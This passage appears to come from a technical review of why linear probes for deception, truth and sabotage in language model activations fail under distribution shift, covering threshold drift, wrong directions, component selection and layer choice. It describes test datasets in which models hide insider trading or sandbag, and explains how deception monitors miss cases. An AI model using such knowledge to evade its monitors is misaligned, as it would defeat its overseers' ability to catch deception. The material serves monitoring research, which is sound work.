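| 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.897 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.736 |

The direction that ignores the confound has the lowest validation score but is the best detector in the target domain. The direction with the highest validation score relies equally on the concept and the confound. The directions with weights of 0.5 and 2 have the same validation score, but their scores in the target domain differ by 0.16.

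Noisy labels can also make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this happened when many training labels were wrong, whereas the two accuracies rose together when few were. On a noisy set of satellite images, it happened only when the models fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and stopping training early made the two accuracies rise together again. A probe with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples can easily fit every label, so a strong penalty on its weights may be worthwhile even if it lowers the validation score.

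Teney and colleagues think that earlier studies missed inverse relationships partly because of how they chose their models. Researchers often discard any model that isn't close to the best on validation data before testing the rest on shifted data. The remaining models' validation scores barely vary, so no relationship can show up. Published comparisons of concept directions often do the same when they keep only the best-scoring layer for each method.

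They think the relationship depends on the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, source and target scores rise together. As more features become misleading, this correlation weakens and may become negative. Under a severe shift, every candidate fails. They call this ordering informal and say nobody can know in advance where a given task falls on it. They recommend tracking performance on several distributions instead of relying on a single score.

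## Telling a missing signal from a misdirected detector

A detector can fail on new data for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The model's activations at the chosen layer may contain no linear signal for the concept in the target domain. The signal may be there, but the source direction may be the wrong one for reading it. Or the direction may still rank the texts correctly, while all the scores have moved relative to the threshold. With labelled target data, a researcher can separate these cases by comparing the source direction with a target-trained probe:

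| Cause | AUROC of the source direction | AUROC of a target-trained probe | Accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | Low | Low | Low |
| Wrong direction | Low | High | Low |
| Shifted threshold | High | High | Low |

### When the target-trained probe fails too

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) contains a possible case of a missing signal. Under one set of instructions, a truth probe trained on an arithmetic task had an AUROC of only 0.59 on held-out examples of the same task. The paper attributes failures on harder tasks to activations that remain "highly entangled". If so, no other linear direction at that layer would do much better.

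A low score from a target-trained probe may only mean that the researchers read the activations in the wrong place. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a last-token probe on long descriptions of regulatory cases. It scored 0.46, and even the best layer, picked with the test labels, reached only 0.53, so the signal looked absent. But most of the cases were longer than the window of text the researchers gave the model, and another team's detector, which used the full text, did work on them. On shorter cases, averaging over all the tokens instead of reading the last one lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.853. So it makes sense to check truncation, pooling and layer before concluding that a model doesn't represent the concept.

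### When only the source direction fails

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes failed transfer between question sets as "one of orientation, not of absence", meaning that the signal is still present but lies in a different direction. Probes trained to recognise correct answers on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval. A probe refitted on HaluEval scored 0.99, though a confound in that dataset may have inflated the score. Stacey and colleagues draw the same conclusion about uncertainty probes, because linear probes still work when trained and tested on the same dataset.

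The two directions in the HaluEval example were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08 in absolute value. AUROC depends on the cosine weighted by the target covariance, so a nearly perpendicular direction can still score well below 0.5. Under the normal model used earlier, a direction that scores 0.18 where the best one scores 0.99 has a weighted cosine of $-0.915/2.326$, or about −0.39, which means it points partly opposite to the best direction under that weighting.

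Finding that the direction is wrong leaves the cause unknown. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained under one prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with that prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 with an adapted prompt, on a measure that combines missed and false labels. Padding of the same length degraded the probe in a similar way, so the drop doesn't establish that the adaptation changed how the model represented the labels.

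### When only the threshold has moved

In the earlier example of six texts, adding 4 to every score left the AUROC at 8/9 but cut accuracy from 5/6 to 3/6. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 6.5 restores the accuracy. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the receiver operating characteristic curve unchanged. A method that only rescales the scores therefore can't improve AUROC.

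Without labels, a developer has to estimate how far the scores have moved. In the example, the average score rises from 1.5 to 5.5, which gives the correct shift of 4. But comparing averages works only if deception is equally common in both batches. Suppose the new batch instead contains one deceptive text, scoring 7, and five honest ones, scoring 6, 4, 4, 3 and 3. These scores also include the extra 4 points, but their average is 4.5, so the developer estimates a shift of 3 and sets the new threshold at 5.5. The monitor then flags the honest text that scored 6, although a threshold of 6.5 would have classified all six texts correctly.

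More generally, let $b$ be the true shift, $g$ the gap between the average deceptive and average honest scores, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ the shares of deceptive texts in the source and target data. The difference between the two overall averages is

$$\hat b = b + (\pi_T - \pi_S)\,g.$$

If half the source texts are deceptive and almost none of the target texts are, the estimate is too low by half the gap between the two classes' average scores. A threshold set midway between those averages then moves to the honest average, and the monitor flags about half of honest texts.

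Zhou and Wang saw this kind of error in a detector of faked speech. When the threshold was set separately for each dataset so that the detector rejected genuine recordings as often as it accepted fakes, its error rate was 0.21% on the source data and 11.2% on recordings from the internet. The detector ranked the internet recordings less accurately, but keeping the source threshold caused far more errors, with 78.7% of genuine speech rejected. Matching the average activations of the two datasets raised this to 93.2%. The formula predicts an error in this direction because about 10% of the source recordings were genuine, compared with 63% of the internet recordings.

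Another correction worked better. It treated the highest-scoring quarter of recordings as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then placed the threshold between them. The average of the two error rates fell from 39.5% to 24.4%. On a second dataset, where 96% of the recordings were fake, both quarters were mostly fakes, and the corrected detector accepted every recording.

When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all unlabelled traffic is harmless, so a monitor's false-alarm rate can be limited without labels. If the monitor flags the highest-scoring 1% of conversations and a share $\pi$ of all conversations is deceptive, its false-alarm rate can't exceed $1\%/(1-\pi)$. With one deceptive conversation in 1,000, that limit is 1.001%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studies probes after their underlying model is updated, also aims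 its label-free repairs at the false-alarm rate, because that rate depends only on harmless texts. Flagging a fixed share limits how many conversations people have to review, but it doesn't show how much deception the monitor catches.

Sadhu and colleagues found threshold shift in language model activations. They fitted difference-of-means directions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to detect violations of written rules in 20 domains, such as data protection and healthcare, and tested each direction on the other 19. The average AUROC was 0.952 in a direction's own domain and 0.943 in the others. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave a median rate of 7% in a new domain, but the rate was between 26% and 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Average accuracy did not reveal this problem, since it fell only from 90.3% to 88.0% with a threshold midway between the classes.

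A stable AUROC doesn't prove that a direction tracks the intended concept. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each text or replaced it with another domain's rule, detection hardly changed. The directions seem to detect cases that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

### Selecting components that transfer

If the signal is present but the direction is wrong, a better direction exists but must be found without many target labels. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to do this by restricting which parts of the activation a probe could use. They averaged the activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the assistant's reply. Their source data were 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies from the Roleplaying scenarios, which remained after they removed the ambiguous ones.

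The tests used three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used insider information. In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden its use of that information, and someone asks it to confirm that it did nothing wrong. In Sandbagging, the model is told to underperform on certain tasks.

A logistic regression probe trained on the full source activations scored 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the three targets. Target-trained probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they used only the first 100 principal components of the source activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. The signal was therefore present in all three targets, even within those components, and the source probe mostly missed it in two.

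Yoo and Skapars then looked for a small subset of these components on which a source-trained probe would transfer. Their greedy search starts with an empty subset and tries adding each of the 100 components. For each candidate, it fits a probe to the source data using only the subset and that candidate, then measures the probe's AUROC on labelled target data. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most and repeats with the remaining components until no addition improves the score by more than 0.001. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target.

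This can help for the same reason that removing a confound does. A probe that can use every component will use those that raise its score on the source data, even if they cause errors in the target domain.

| Probe | Target labels used | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, full activation | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, components chosen by a language model | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
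| Source-trained, components chosen by greedy search | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained | To fit the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars ran the greedy search on four fifths of the target data and scored the result on the held-out fifth. Because the search uses target labels, the score doesn't estimate performance on an unlabeled domain. Yoo and Skapars treat it as an upper bound on what choosing components could achieve, though it isn't a strict bound because a greedy search can miss a better combination. A developer with enough labels to run the search could do slightly better by training a probe on them directly.

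The search could also succeed without finding anything that the domains share. Suppose that 100 uncorrelated components matter equally in the target domain, and that the source probe gives them equal weights with random signs. The two probes then have nothing in common, but about half the signs match by luck. Keeping only the 50 components that match gives a direction whose cosine with the best target direction is

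$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{50}\,\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.71.$$

If the best direction scores 0.95, this one scores about 0.88 under the same normal model. Real components aren't equally important, so the example doesn't estimate how much luck contributed to the actual results. Repeating the search with shuffled source labels would provide that estimate, but Yoo and Skapars don't report such a control.

Five of the listed components appeared in the subsets for more than one target, and none appeared in all three. Random subsets of the same sizes would share three or four, so the search may have found three different sets of useful components rather than a single subspace for deception.

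Simpler ways of choosing components didn't work reliably. Components with the largest weights in the source probe transferred about as well as the full activation. Those with the largest weights in a target-trained probe did well on Insider Trading Report but worse than chance on Sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive replies in the target domain and still make detection worse if its weight, learned from the source data, has the wrong sign.

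A language model can select components without target labels. For each component, GPT-5-mini received the eight source examples with the highest projections and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars ran the ratings twice. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 both times. One kept component contrasted denial and deflection with specific details, and another reflected hedging and defensive public-relations language. A component that contrasted medical leave with project updates scored 3, although the greedy search had chosen it for two targets.

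A source probe restricted to the 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary source probe and the greedy search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. It did better on both than a probe using the 19 components with the most variance. A probe using the other 81 components did worse than the restricted probe on all three targets, so the ratings were somewhat informative. Insider Trading Confirm is a weak test of the method because the ordinary probe already did well there.

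The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one source dataset, and only two of the three targets left much room for improvement. Target labels also indirectly influenced the choice of layer, because Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from an earlier study in which it had the highest AUROC across domains. They didn't remove the selected components from the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changed, so the descriptions of what the components encode rest on 16 examples each. The AUROC of 0.662 on Sandbagging is an improvement but still far too low for a monitor.

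### Four hypotheses about deception

Kumar tested four hypotheses about why deception probes fail on the Gemma 3 models. The first three are that the models encode deception as a single direction, as a subspace of several dimensions, or as a cone, in which a direction signals deception but its opposite does not signal honesty. The fourth is that the probes detect entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, which sometimes differs between honest and deceptive answers.

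He rejects the single direction partly because a probe using only the first principal component scored between 0.609 and 0.804 on instructed lies, while probes using five components scored between 0.908 and 0.990. But any logistic regression probe scores texts along one direction, however many components it uses, and his ordinary probes scored at least 0.998 this way. The comparison shows that the direction with the most variance is not the deception direction, so the one-component probe has the same weakness as LAT. The failed transfer between his datasets is better evidence against a universal direction, but transfer could also fail if a universal direction existed and the probes had relied on prompt cues instead.

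To test the subspace hypothesis, Kumar computed the principal components of the differences between paired activations. He compared the variance along each component with the variance after randomly flipping the signs of the differences, and no component exceeded the random level. But if each flip reverses a whole difference vector, the test has almost no chance of finding a component. Reversing a vector affects the principal components only through centring, which removes the consistent part from the real differences but not from the flipped ones. In all eight comparisons he reports, the largest real variance was 0.798 to 1.000 times the random level, as expected if the flips reverse whole vectors.

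Kumar leaves the cone hypothesis open but gives stronger evidence against the idea that the probe tracks entropy. Across four models and three datasets, the correlation between entropy and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign varied. Removing everything in the activations that correlated with entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

He also considered a simpler explanation, that the probes failed because their training data were too narrow. Across his eight styles of reply, the ordinary probes averaged 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, from the smallest model to the largest. He then trained new probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models on the original data plus answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic). On the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic), the new probes averaged 0.979 and 0.983.

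Kumar concludes that varied training repaired the failure, but most of the improvement in the larger model appeared without it. The first experiment used layer 27, where the ordinary probe averaged 0.485 on the four unseen styles. The second used layer 34, where the ordinary probe already averaged 0.921, and training on more styles added only 0.062. The smaller model's ordinary probe also scored 0.542 on robotic answers in the first experiment and 0.993 in the second, a difference that is not explained. Adding styles to the training data seems to help, but these results can't show that it makes a probe work when it would otherwise perform at chance.

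### Unseen styles and unseen situations

Every style in Kumar's test uses the same pair of instructions, one to answer honestly and one to "deliberately give a false answer". A probe that detected the second instruction under any style would score perfectly. Kumar considers this the more likely possibility, since his original probes scored failed lies as highly as successful ones. He doesn't report how the style-trained probes did on roleplayed lies or on MASK, which would show whether they had learned anything about deception in other situations.

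Test data on new topics can also contain the same cue that a probe learned in training. *Rift* (2026) trained each probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 at intermediate layers, but all the lies shared a template, which the paper notes the probe may have learned. With 12 facts per subject, even a perfect score has a wide margin of error.

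Sadhu and colleagues tested both small and large changes between training and test data. They pooled 11 datasets, some about regulation and some about unsafe content, and fitted a difference-of-means direction, leaving out one dataset at a time. The average AUROC on the omitted dataset was 0.728, the same as a word-count classifier's. When they left out all the datasets of one kind, the AUROC on the omitted kind was 0.55 in one case and 0.48 in the other. Varied training data helped only when some of it was similar to the target data.

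There may also be no direction that works in every situation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* removed from the activations the subspace that predicts one type of truth, then retrained probes on what remained. The new probes still separated their own data perfectly. They transferred well to some domains but failed completely on others, so some directions seem to work in several domains but not all. Natarajan and colleagues recommend specialised deception probes for similar reasons. Success on an unseen style is therefore evidence that a direction will work on other styles, but a test of unseen situations has to change how the deception arises.

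### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Unlabelled target texts and some idea of how common the concept is, or a few labels | A shifted threshold |
| Use more varied pairs | New source data that vary the features likely to change | A wrong direction, for changes resembling those in training |
| Restrict the subspace | Source data and a way to judge which components will transfer | A wrong direction, if the source data give those components the right signs |
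| Label a few target texts | Examples with and without the concept | A wrong direction or a shifted threshold |

If the signal is missing, none of these will help, and the developer has to read the activations elsewhere or use another kind of detector.

Collecting more varied pairs requires no data from the target domain, but variety alone may not help much. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained 640 probes on a large Qwen model to detect sabotage, varying how many families of scenarios the training examples came from while keeping the number of examples fixed. More families clearly improved AUROC in only 16 of 108 comparisons. That is more than chance would produce, and a test with only ten repetitions can miss small gains, but the result gives little reason to expect much from adding scenarios indiscriminately. *The Confidence Manifold* found larger gains in three instruction-tuned models, where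 training on several question sets instead of one raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points. In GPT-2, the same change raised average AUROC only from 0.500 to 0.503.

A few labels from the new data can reset a threshold quite well. Sadhu and colleagues applied existing safety classifiers to regulatory cases, where they caught few violations at their original thresholds. Setting a new threshold with ten labelled pairs raised Qwen3Guard's F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.158 to 0.766. With all the available labels, it reached 0.804. WildGuard's F1 rose from 0.124 to 0.691, only slightly above the 0.667 that flagging every case would score, since half the cases were violations.

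The same labels can help identify why detection failed, within limits. With ten deceptive and ten honest target texts, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.12. A sample this size is enough to recognise that a direction with an AUROC of 0.15 is reversed, but not to tell whether a detector's true AUROC is 0.70 or 0.85. Training and testing a probe on so few target texts would be even less reliable, so a developer may discover that detection has failed well before having enough labels to tell whether the signal is missing or the direction is wrong.

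## Choosing a layer under distribution shift

A detector can fail because it reads the wrong layer, even if the model represents the concept clearly a few layers away. Detectors at many layers may score almost the same on held-out source data but very differently in the target domain.

### Why the best layer moves

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find where truth becomes readable, on nine tasks of increasing difficulty. Six tasks are about cities. They range from plain statements, such as "The city of Boston is in the United States", through negated statements and pairs of facts, to statements that require counting over five or six cities. The other three tasks are equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

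For the plain statements, the negated ones and the pairs of facts, probes were almost perfect by the early or middle layers. For arithmetic and the longer counting tasks, truth became readable much later, probably because the model can look up where Boston is but has to calculate 37 + 15 before it can represent whether 52 is correct. At a layer where a probe for facts already scores near 1.0, the model may not have finished the sum, in which case no direction at that layer could detect arithmetic errors.

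Instructions also change which layer works best. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before each statement, scores on the simplest factual tasks were still near-perfect by the middle layers. But for equations with one or two operations, AUROC rose gradually and peaked only in the final layers, instead of jumping at a particular layer as it had without the question. A developer who chooses a layer using bare statements may therefore choose one that is too early for prompts that ask for a judgement.

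A probe may detect something other than truth even at a layer where truth is readable. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 8, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, they worked on both plain and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues' two truth vectors explain the change. At layer 7, the vector that flips with negation, $t_P$, accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general vector, $t_G$, for about 9%. At layer 12, which they had studied, each vector accounted for about 33%, and $t_G$ dominated at later layers.

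A direction fitted on plain statements works on negated ones only at layers where $t_G$ is the longer vector. In this model, that seems to be the case only after layer 12.

Late layers can have a different confound. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob prompts led the model to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. A probe trained on Alice prompts could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two differ only on Bob prompts. When tested on Bob prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, but results in later layers were less predictable.

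A probe may detect the wording of a statement if the layer is too early, or the model's upcoming output if the layer is too late. In either case, the probe can fit the source labels perfectly.

### The best source score, and ties

The usual rule keeps the layer with the highest score on held-out source data. Suppose that three layers have these AUROCs:

| Layer | Held-out source data | Target domain |
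|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.61 |

The developer sees only the source column, where layers 14 and 20 tie. Bajwa and Poesio's rule of taking the earliest layer gives layer 14, which scores 0.78 in the target domain. The rule in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, which takes the deepest layer, gives layer 20, which scores 0.61. Both rules exclude layer 10 over a difference of 0.005, which one or two misplaced texts could account for.

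Tie-breaking rules apply only to exact ties, so they give limited help in choosing a layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, only two neighbouring layers tied for the top score, while eight others scored almost as well.

Bürger and colleagues choose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false groups to variance within each group. Unlike AUROC, this ratio keeps growing after the groups have separated completely, so layers rarely tie. However, a confound can raise it as easily as the concept can. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* applied the ratio to its own tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

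Marks and Tegmark used their experiment with swapped activations to choose a layer. Such a test rules out layers whose activations don't affect the model's output. But it finds the layers the model uses for statements like those in the test, and the model may use other layers for equations.

### The earliest informative layer

Mallen and colleagues propose a rule that deliberately gives up a little of the source score. A layer $l$ counts as informative if

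$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\big(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5\big),$$

where both AUROCs come from held-out source data and $\text{AUROC}_{\max}$ is the highest at any layer. The rule takes the earliest informative layer. If there is none, it takes the middle layer of the network, though this can happen only when every layer scores below 0.5, since otherwise the best layer passes its own test.

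When the maximum is 1.000, a layer needs at least $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.975$ to qualify. In the invented example, the rule selects layer 10 if no earlier layer also reaches 0.975, and the developer gets 0.84 in the target domain. On Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the rule would select layer 11 or an earlier one, whereas they chose layer 12.

Mallen and colleagues tested the rule with 12 datasets and eight base models. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice prompts and applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob prompts. A probe trained on Bob's labels set the floor, an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on the correct labels in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, 0.87. Logistic regression closed 68% of the gap between these two scores, difference of means 69%, and logistic regression on the paired "true" and "false" versions of each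 question 75%, for an AUROC of about 0.79.

These results are good, but they come only from layers the rule selected, so they can't show whether another rule would have done better. Mallen and colleagues also proposed the rule partly because their own probes transferred best in the middle layers, so the results are not an independent test of it.

Choosing the earliest informative layer can fail, as the probes for plain statements about cities show. They were nearly perfect from layer 8, so the rule would select layer 8 or slightly earlier, in the range where the same probes ranked negated statements backwards. The rule would also cause trouble in a target domain with arithmetic, where truth becomes readable only in later layers. It suits cases where the main risk is that late layers track the model's output, as they may in Mallen and colleagues' data, but it is a poor choice when the early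 layers contain a strong confound.

### What a source-based choice costs

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* measures how much accuracy is lost by choosing a layer on validation data. It compares the layer that scored best on validation data with the layer that scored best on the test data. The task is to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The benchmarks are BigCodeBench and HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems.

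Some of the directions came from the benchmark's own programs. Others came from MBPP+, another set of Python problems, or from tasks that a language model wrote. The researchers also built pairs that differ by a single bug, which they made by changing a correct program automatically, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus. These are the results for difference-of-means directions, averaged over four models and several ways of prompting and pooling:

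| Direction fitted on | Tested on | Layer chosen by validation | Best layer in hindsight | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 56.7% | 61.6% | 4.9 |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 52.8% | 61.7% | 8.9 |
| MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | 35.2% | 49.2% | 14.0 |
| MBPP+ | HumanEval | 44.4% | 57.7% | 13.3 |
| Model-written tasks | BigCodeBench | 21.5% | 40.5% | 19.0 |
| Model-written tasks | HumanEval | 42.6% | 53.3% | 10.7 |
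| Single-bug pairs from BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 19.6% | 36.8% | 17.2 |
| Single-bug pairs from HumanEval | HumanEval | 47.6% | 57.3% | 9.7 |

Layers chosen on validation data scored below the best layers by an average of about 7 points when the validation data came from the benchmark itself and 14 points when it came from elsewhere. Poor layer choice therefore explains part of what looks like poor transfer. Switching from BigCodeBench's own programs to MBPP+ lowered the result on BigCodeBench by 21.5 points with the validation-chosen layers but by only 12.4 points with the best layers, so 9.1 points of the drop came from choosing worse layers.

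A direction fitted on the single-bug pairs from BigCodeBench ranked the correct program above the buggy one in 83.3% of held-out pairs, close to the best validation result. But on the benchmark's own programs it did worse than chance, although the best layer would have done clearly better than chance.

These gaps between the chosen layer and the best layer in hindsight are somewhat overestimated, because the best layer's lead is partly luck. That probably explains why the gap on HumanEval is 8.9 points even without any shift. Only a tenth of the problems, about 16, were available for choosing the layer, compared with about 114 in BigCodeBench.

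The best choice of tokens also differs between benchmarks. With a plain prompt, averaging over all the tokens of a program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval the last token did better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64% for averaging. So a developer who chooses which tokens to use on one benchmark and then searches over layers on another may already have excluded the best detector.

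### Several source domains

With labelled data from several domains, a developer can look for a layer that works in all of them. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, which covers five open-weight models, averages validation scores over five question-answering datasets when a sixth is the target. It divides the questions in each source dataset into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation. At each layer $j$, it fits a difference-of-means direction in every source dataset $s$, and it takes the layer with the highest average score on the validation questions:

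$$\hat\jmath = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}^{\text{val}}_{s,j}.$$

Averaging makes it less likely that one unusual dataset determines the layer. But each direction is tested only on the dataset it came from, so the average doesn't measure whether directions transfer. If a layer represents correctness differently in every dataset, it can have a perfect average and still produce directions that fail on a sixth dataset.

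Leaving out one domain at a time gives a better test with the same data. For each layer, the developer fits a direction on all source domains except one, scores it on the domain left out, and repeats this for each domain. The developer then picks the layer with the best average score and refits the direction there on all the source data.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose that the developer in the invented example also has a second labelled source domain, with these AUROCs:

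| Layer | First source, own validation | Second source, own validation | Average when each is tested on the other | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.960 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The validation averages are 0.978, 0.988 and 0.995. The averaging rule selects layer 20, which has the highest average but performs worst in the target domain. Leaving one domain out selects layer 10, which performs best there.

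Leaving a domain out works better in this example because the change between the two sources resembles the change to the target, and the rule depends on that resemblance in practice too. If all the sources contain lies told under instructions in a system prompt, and differ only in topic, the rule will find a layer that works on new topics, but not necessarily on a character who lies to get something. The estimate is also noisy with few domains. Six datasets give only six transfer results per layer, so one odd dataset can change the average a good deal.

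### A few labels from the target domain

A handful of target labels is too few to train a good probe in thousands of dimensions, but choosing among three layers requires much less information. Suppose the developer has ten positive and ten negative texts from the target domain. The standard error of the estimated AUROC is then about 0.09 at layer 10, where the true AUROC is 0.84, and about 0.13 at layer 20, where the true AUROC is 0.61.

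All the layers are tested on the same texts, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison. If the estimates at two layers have a correlation of 0.5, the developer will see that layer 10 is better than layer 20 about 98% of the time. Layer 14 will look better than layer 10 about 27% of the time, but it is only 0.06 worse. Twenty labels are therefore enough to avoid a layer as poor as layer 20, though they may not identify the best one. With all 32 layers as candidates, a poor layer is more likely to score highest by chance, so it helps to shortlist layers using the source data first.

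The code study tested this with more labels. For the single-bug directions from BigCodeBench, choosing the layer on a separate tenth of the benchmark's own problems raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, close to the 36.8% of the best layer in hindsight. For HumanEval, the same change raised it only from 47.6% to 48.6%. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* concludes that the bug pairs from HumanEval had already led to essentially the right layer. The remaining gap to the best layer supports this, since it is 8.7 points, almost the same as the 8.9 points without shift. On both benchmarks, choosing the layer with target labels reduced the gap to about its size without shift.

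Experiments on images show how much choosing a layer with target labels can improve accuracy. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of frozen, trained image networks. In one set of tests, they fitted the classifiers on source images alone and used labelled images from the shifted distribution only to choose the layer and training settings. They measured accuracy on the group of images where the classifier did worst.

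On CelebA, a set of face photographs, this accuracy was 82.0% at the chosen layer and 56.0% at the last layer before the output. On Waterbirds, which has birds against different backgrounds, it was 87.1% and 79.4%. The best layer varied between datasets, but the layer just before the usual one did better than the usual one on every dataset compared layer by layer. In these networks, a developer could therefore have improved accuracy without any target labels by moving back one layer.

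Uselis and Oh call this setting "zero-shot" because the classifier never trains on shifted data. They say that they do use shifted data to choose the layer, and that this is common practice in the field. However, a developer with no target labels couldn't repeat the procedure. The size of the gains in image networks also may not carry over to language models, because a language model's last layers have to produce the next word.

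Target labels can do more than choose a layer. After fixing the layer with source data, *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* trains one detector for each source dataset and another on the few labelled target questions. It then combines their scores:

$$f(h) = b + \sum_{s} w_s\,\psi_s(h), \qquad w_s \ge 0, \quad \sum_s w_s = 1.$$

Here $\psi_s(h)$ is the standardised score from detector $s$, and the weights $w_s$ and offset $b$ are fitted to the target labels. Scoring the target-trained detector on its own training examples would unfairly increase its weight, so the method splits the target questions into three parts and scores each part with a version of that detector trained on the other two.

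With 25 target questions, the combination detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.742 for the detector trained on the target alone. With 50 questions, the figures were 0.817 and 0.773. The advantage shrinks with more labels. On TriviaQA, it fell from 0.043 with 25 questions to 0.001 with the full training set. Both detectors read the same layer, so these gains come from combining detectors and are not evidence of whether the layer was a good choice.

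The 25 questions also required 375 labelled answers, because each question had three wordings and each wording had five answers. These could be labelled automatically by comparing them with reference answers. For deception there is usually no reference answer, so a person would have to judge each case.

### Unlabelled target data

Unlabelled conversations are much easier to collect. They can show how far the activations at each layer have moved, though not whether the concept has moved with them. Uselis and Oh measure this movement with a sensitivity score. If $D(A, B)$ is the average squared distance between an activation from set $A$ and one from set $B$, the score at a layer is

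$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|\,1 - \frac{D(\text{source}, \text{target})}{D(\text{source}, \text{source})}\,\right|.$$

One measure of distribution shift at a layer compares how far target activations are from source activations with how far source activations are from each other, and is zero when the two distances are equal. Uselis and Oh computed it separately for groups such as blond men. For the rarer groups, it was lower at intermediate layers than at the last layer before the output. They suggest that this stability is why the intermediate layers generalise better.

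They used the score to explain their results but didn't test it as a way to choose a layer. Their groups also depend on labels, since the classifier had to predict hair colour. A developer could drop the groups and compare all source texts with all target texts, but these experiments don't show how well that would work, especially for concept directions in a language model.

The sensitivity can miss a shift in the mean. In one dimension, if the source activations have variance 1 and the target activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and a mean shifted by $b$, the sensitivity is $|\sigma^2 + b^2 - 1|/2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $b = 1$, it is 0.5. With $\sigma^2 = 0.36$ and $b = 0.8$, it is 0, because the decrease in variance cancels the effect of the shift in the mean.

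The score can also be 0 when a detector fails completely. If the activations occupy the same places in both domains but the labels have swapped, as in one of the models used to illustrate Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the swap can't be detected from unlabelled data. A layer that contains no information about the concept may also be very stable. At most, the score could help choose among layers that already do well on source data.

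### Averaging several layers

A developer who can't tell which layer is best could standardise the scores at several layers and average them. This works better the less the layers make the same mistakes. Suppose the scores at layers 10, 14 and 20 of the invented example follow normal distributions with equal spread. The average then has an AUROC in the target domain of 0.88 if the layers' errors are independent, 0.80 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.77 if it is 0.8.

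Layers that add to the same residual stream are likely to produce similar errors, so 0.77 to 0.80 is a more realistic range for averaging. That is below layer 10's 0.84 but above the 0.74 expected from picking one of the three layers at random. Averaging reduces the risk of relying on a bad layer, but it does badly if many of the layers share a fault, as with the early layers that rank negated statements backwards.

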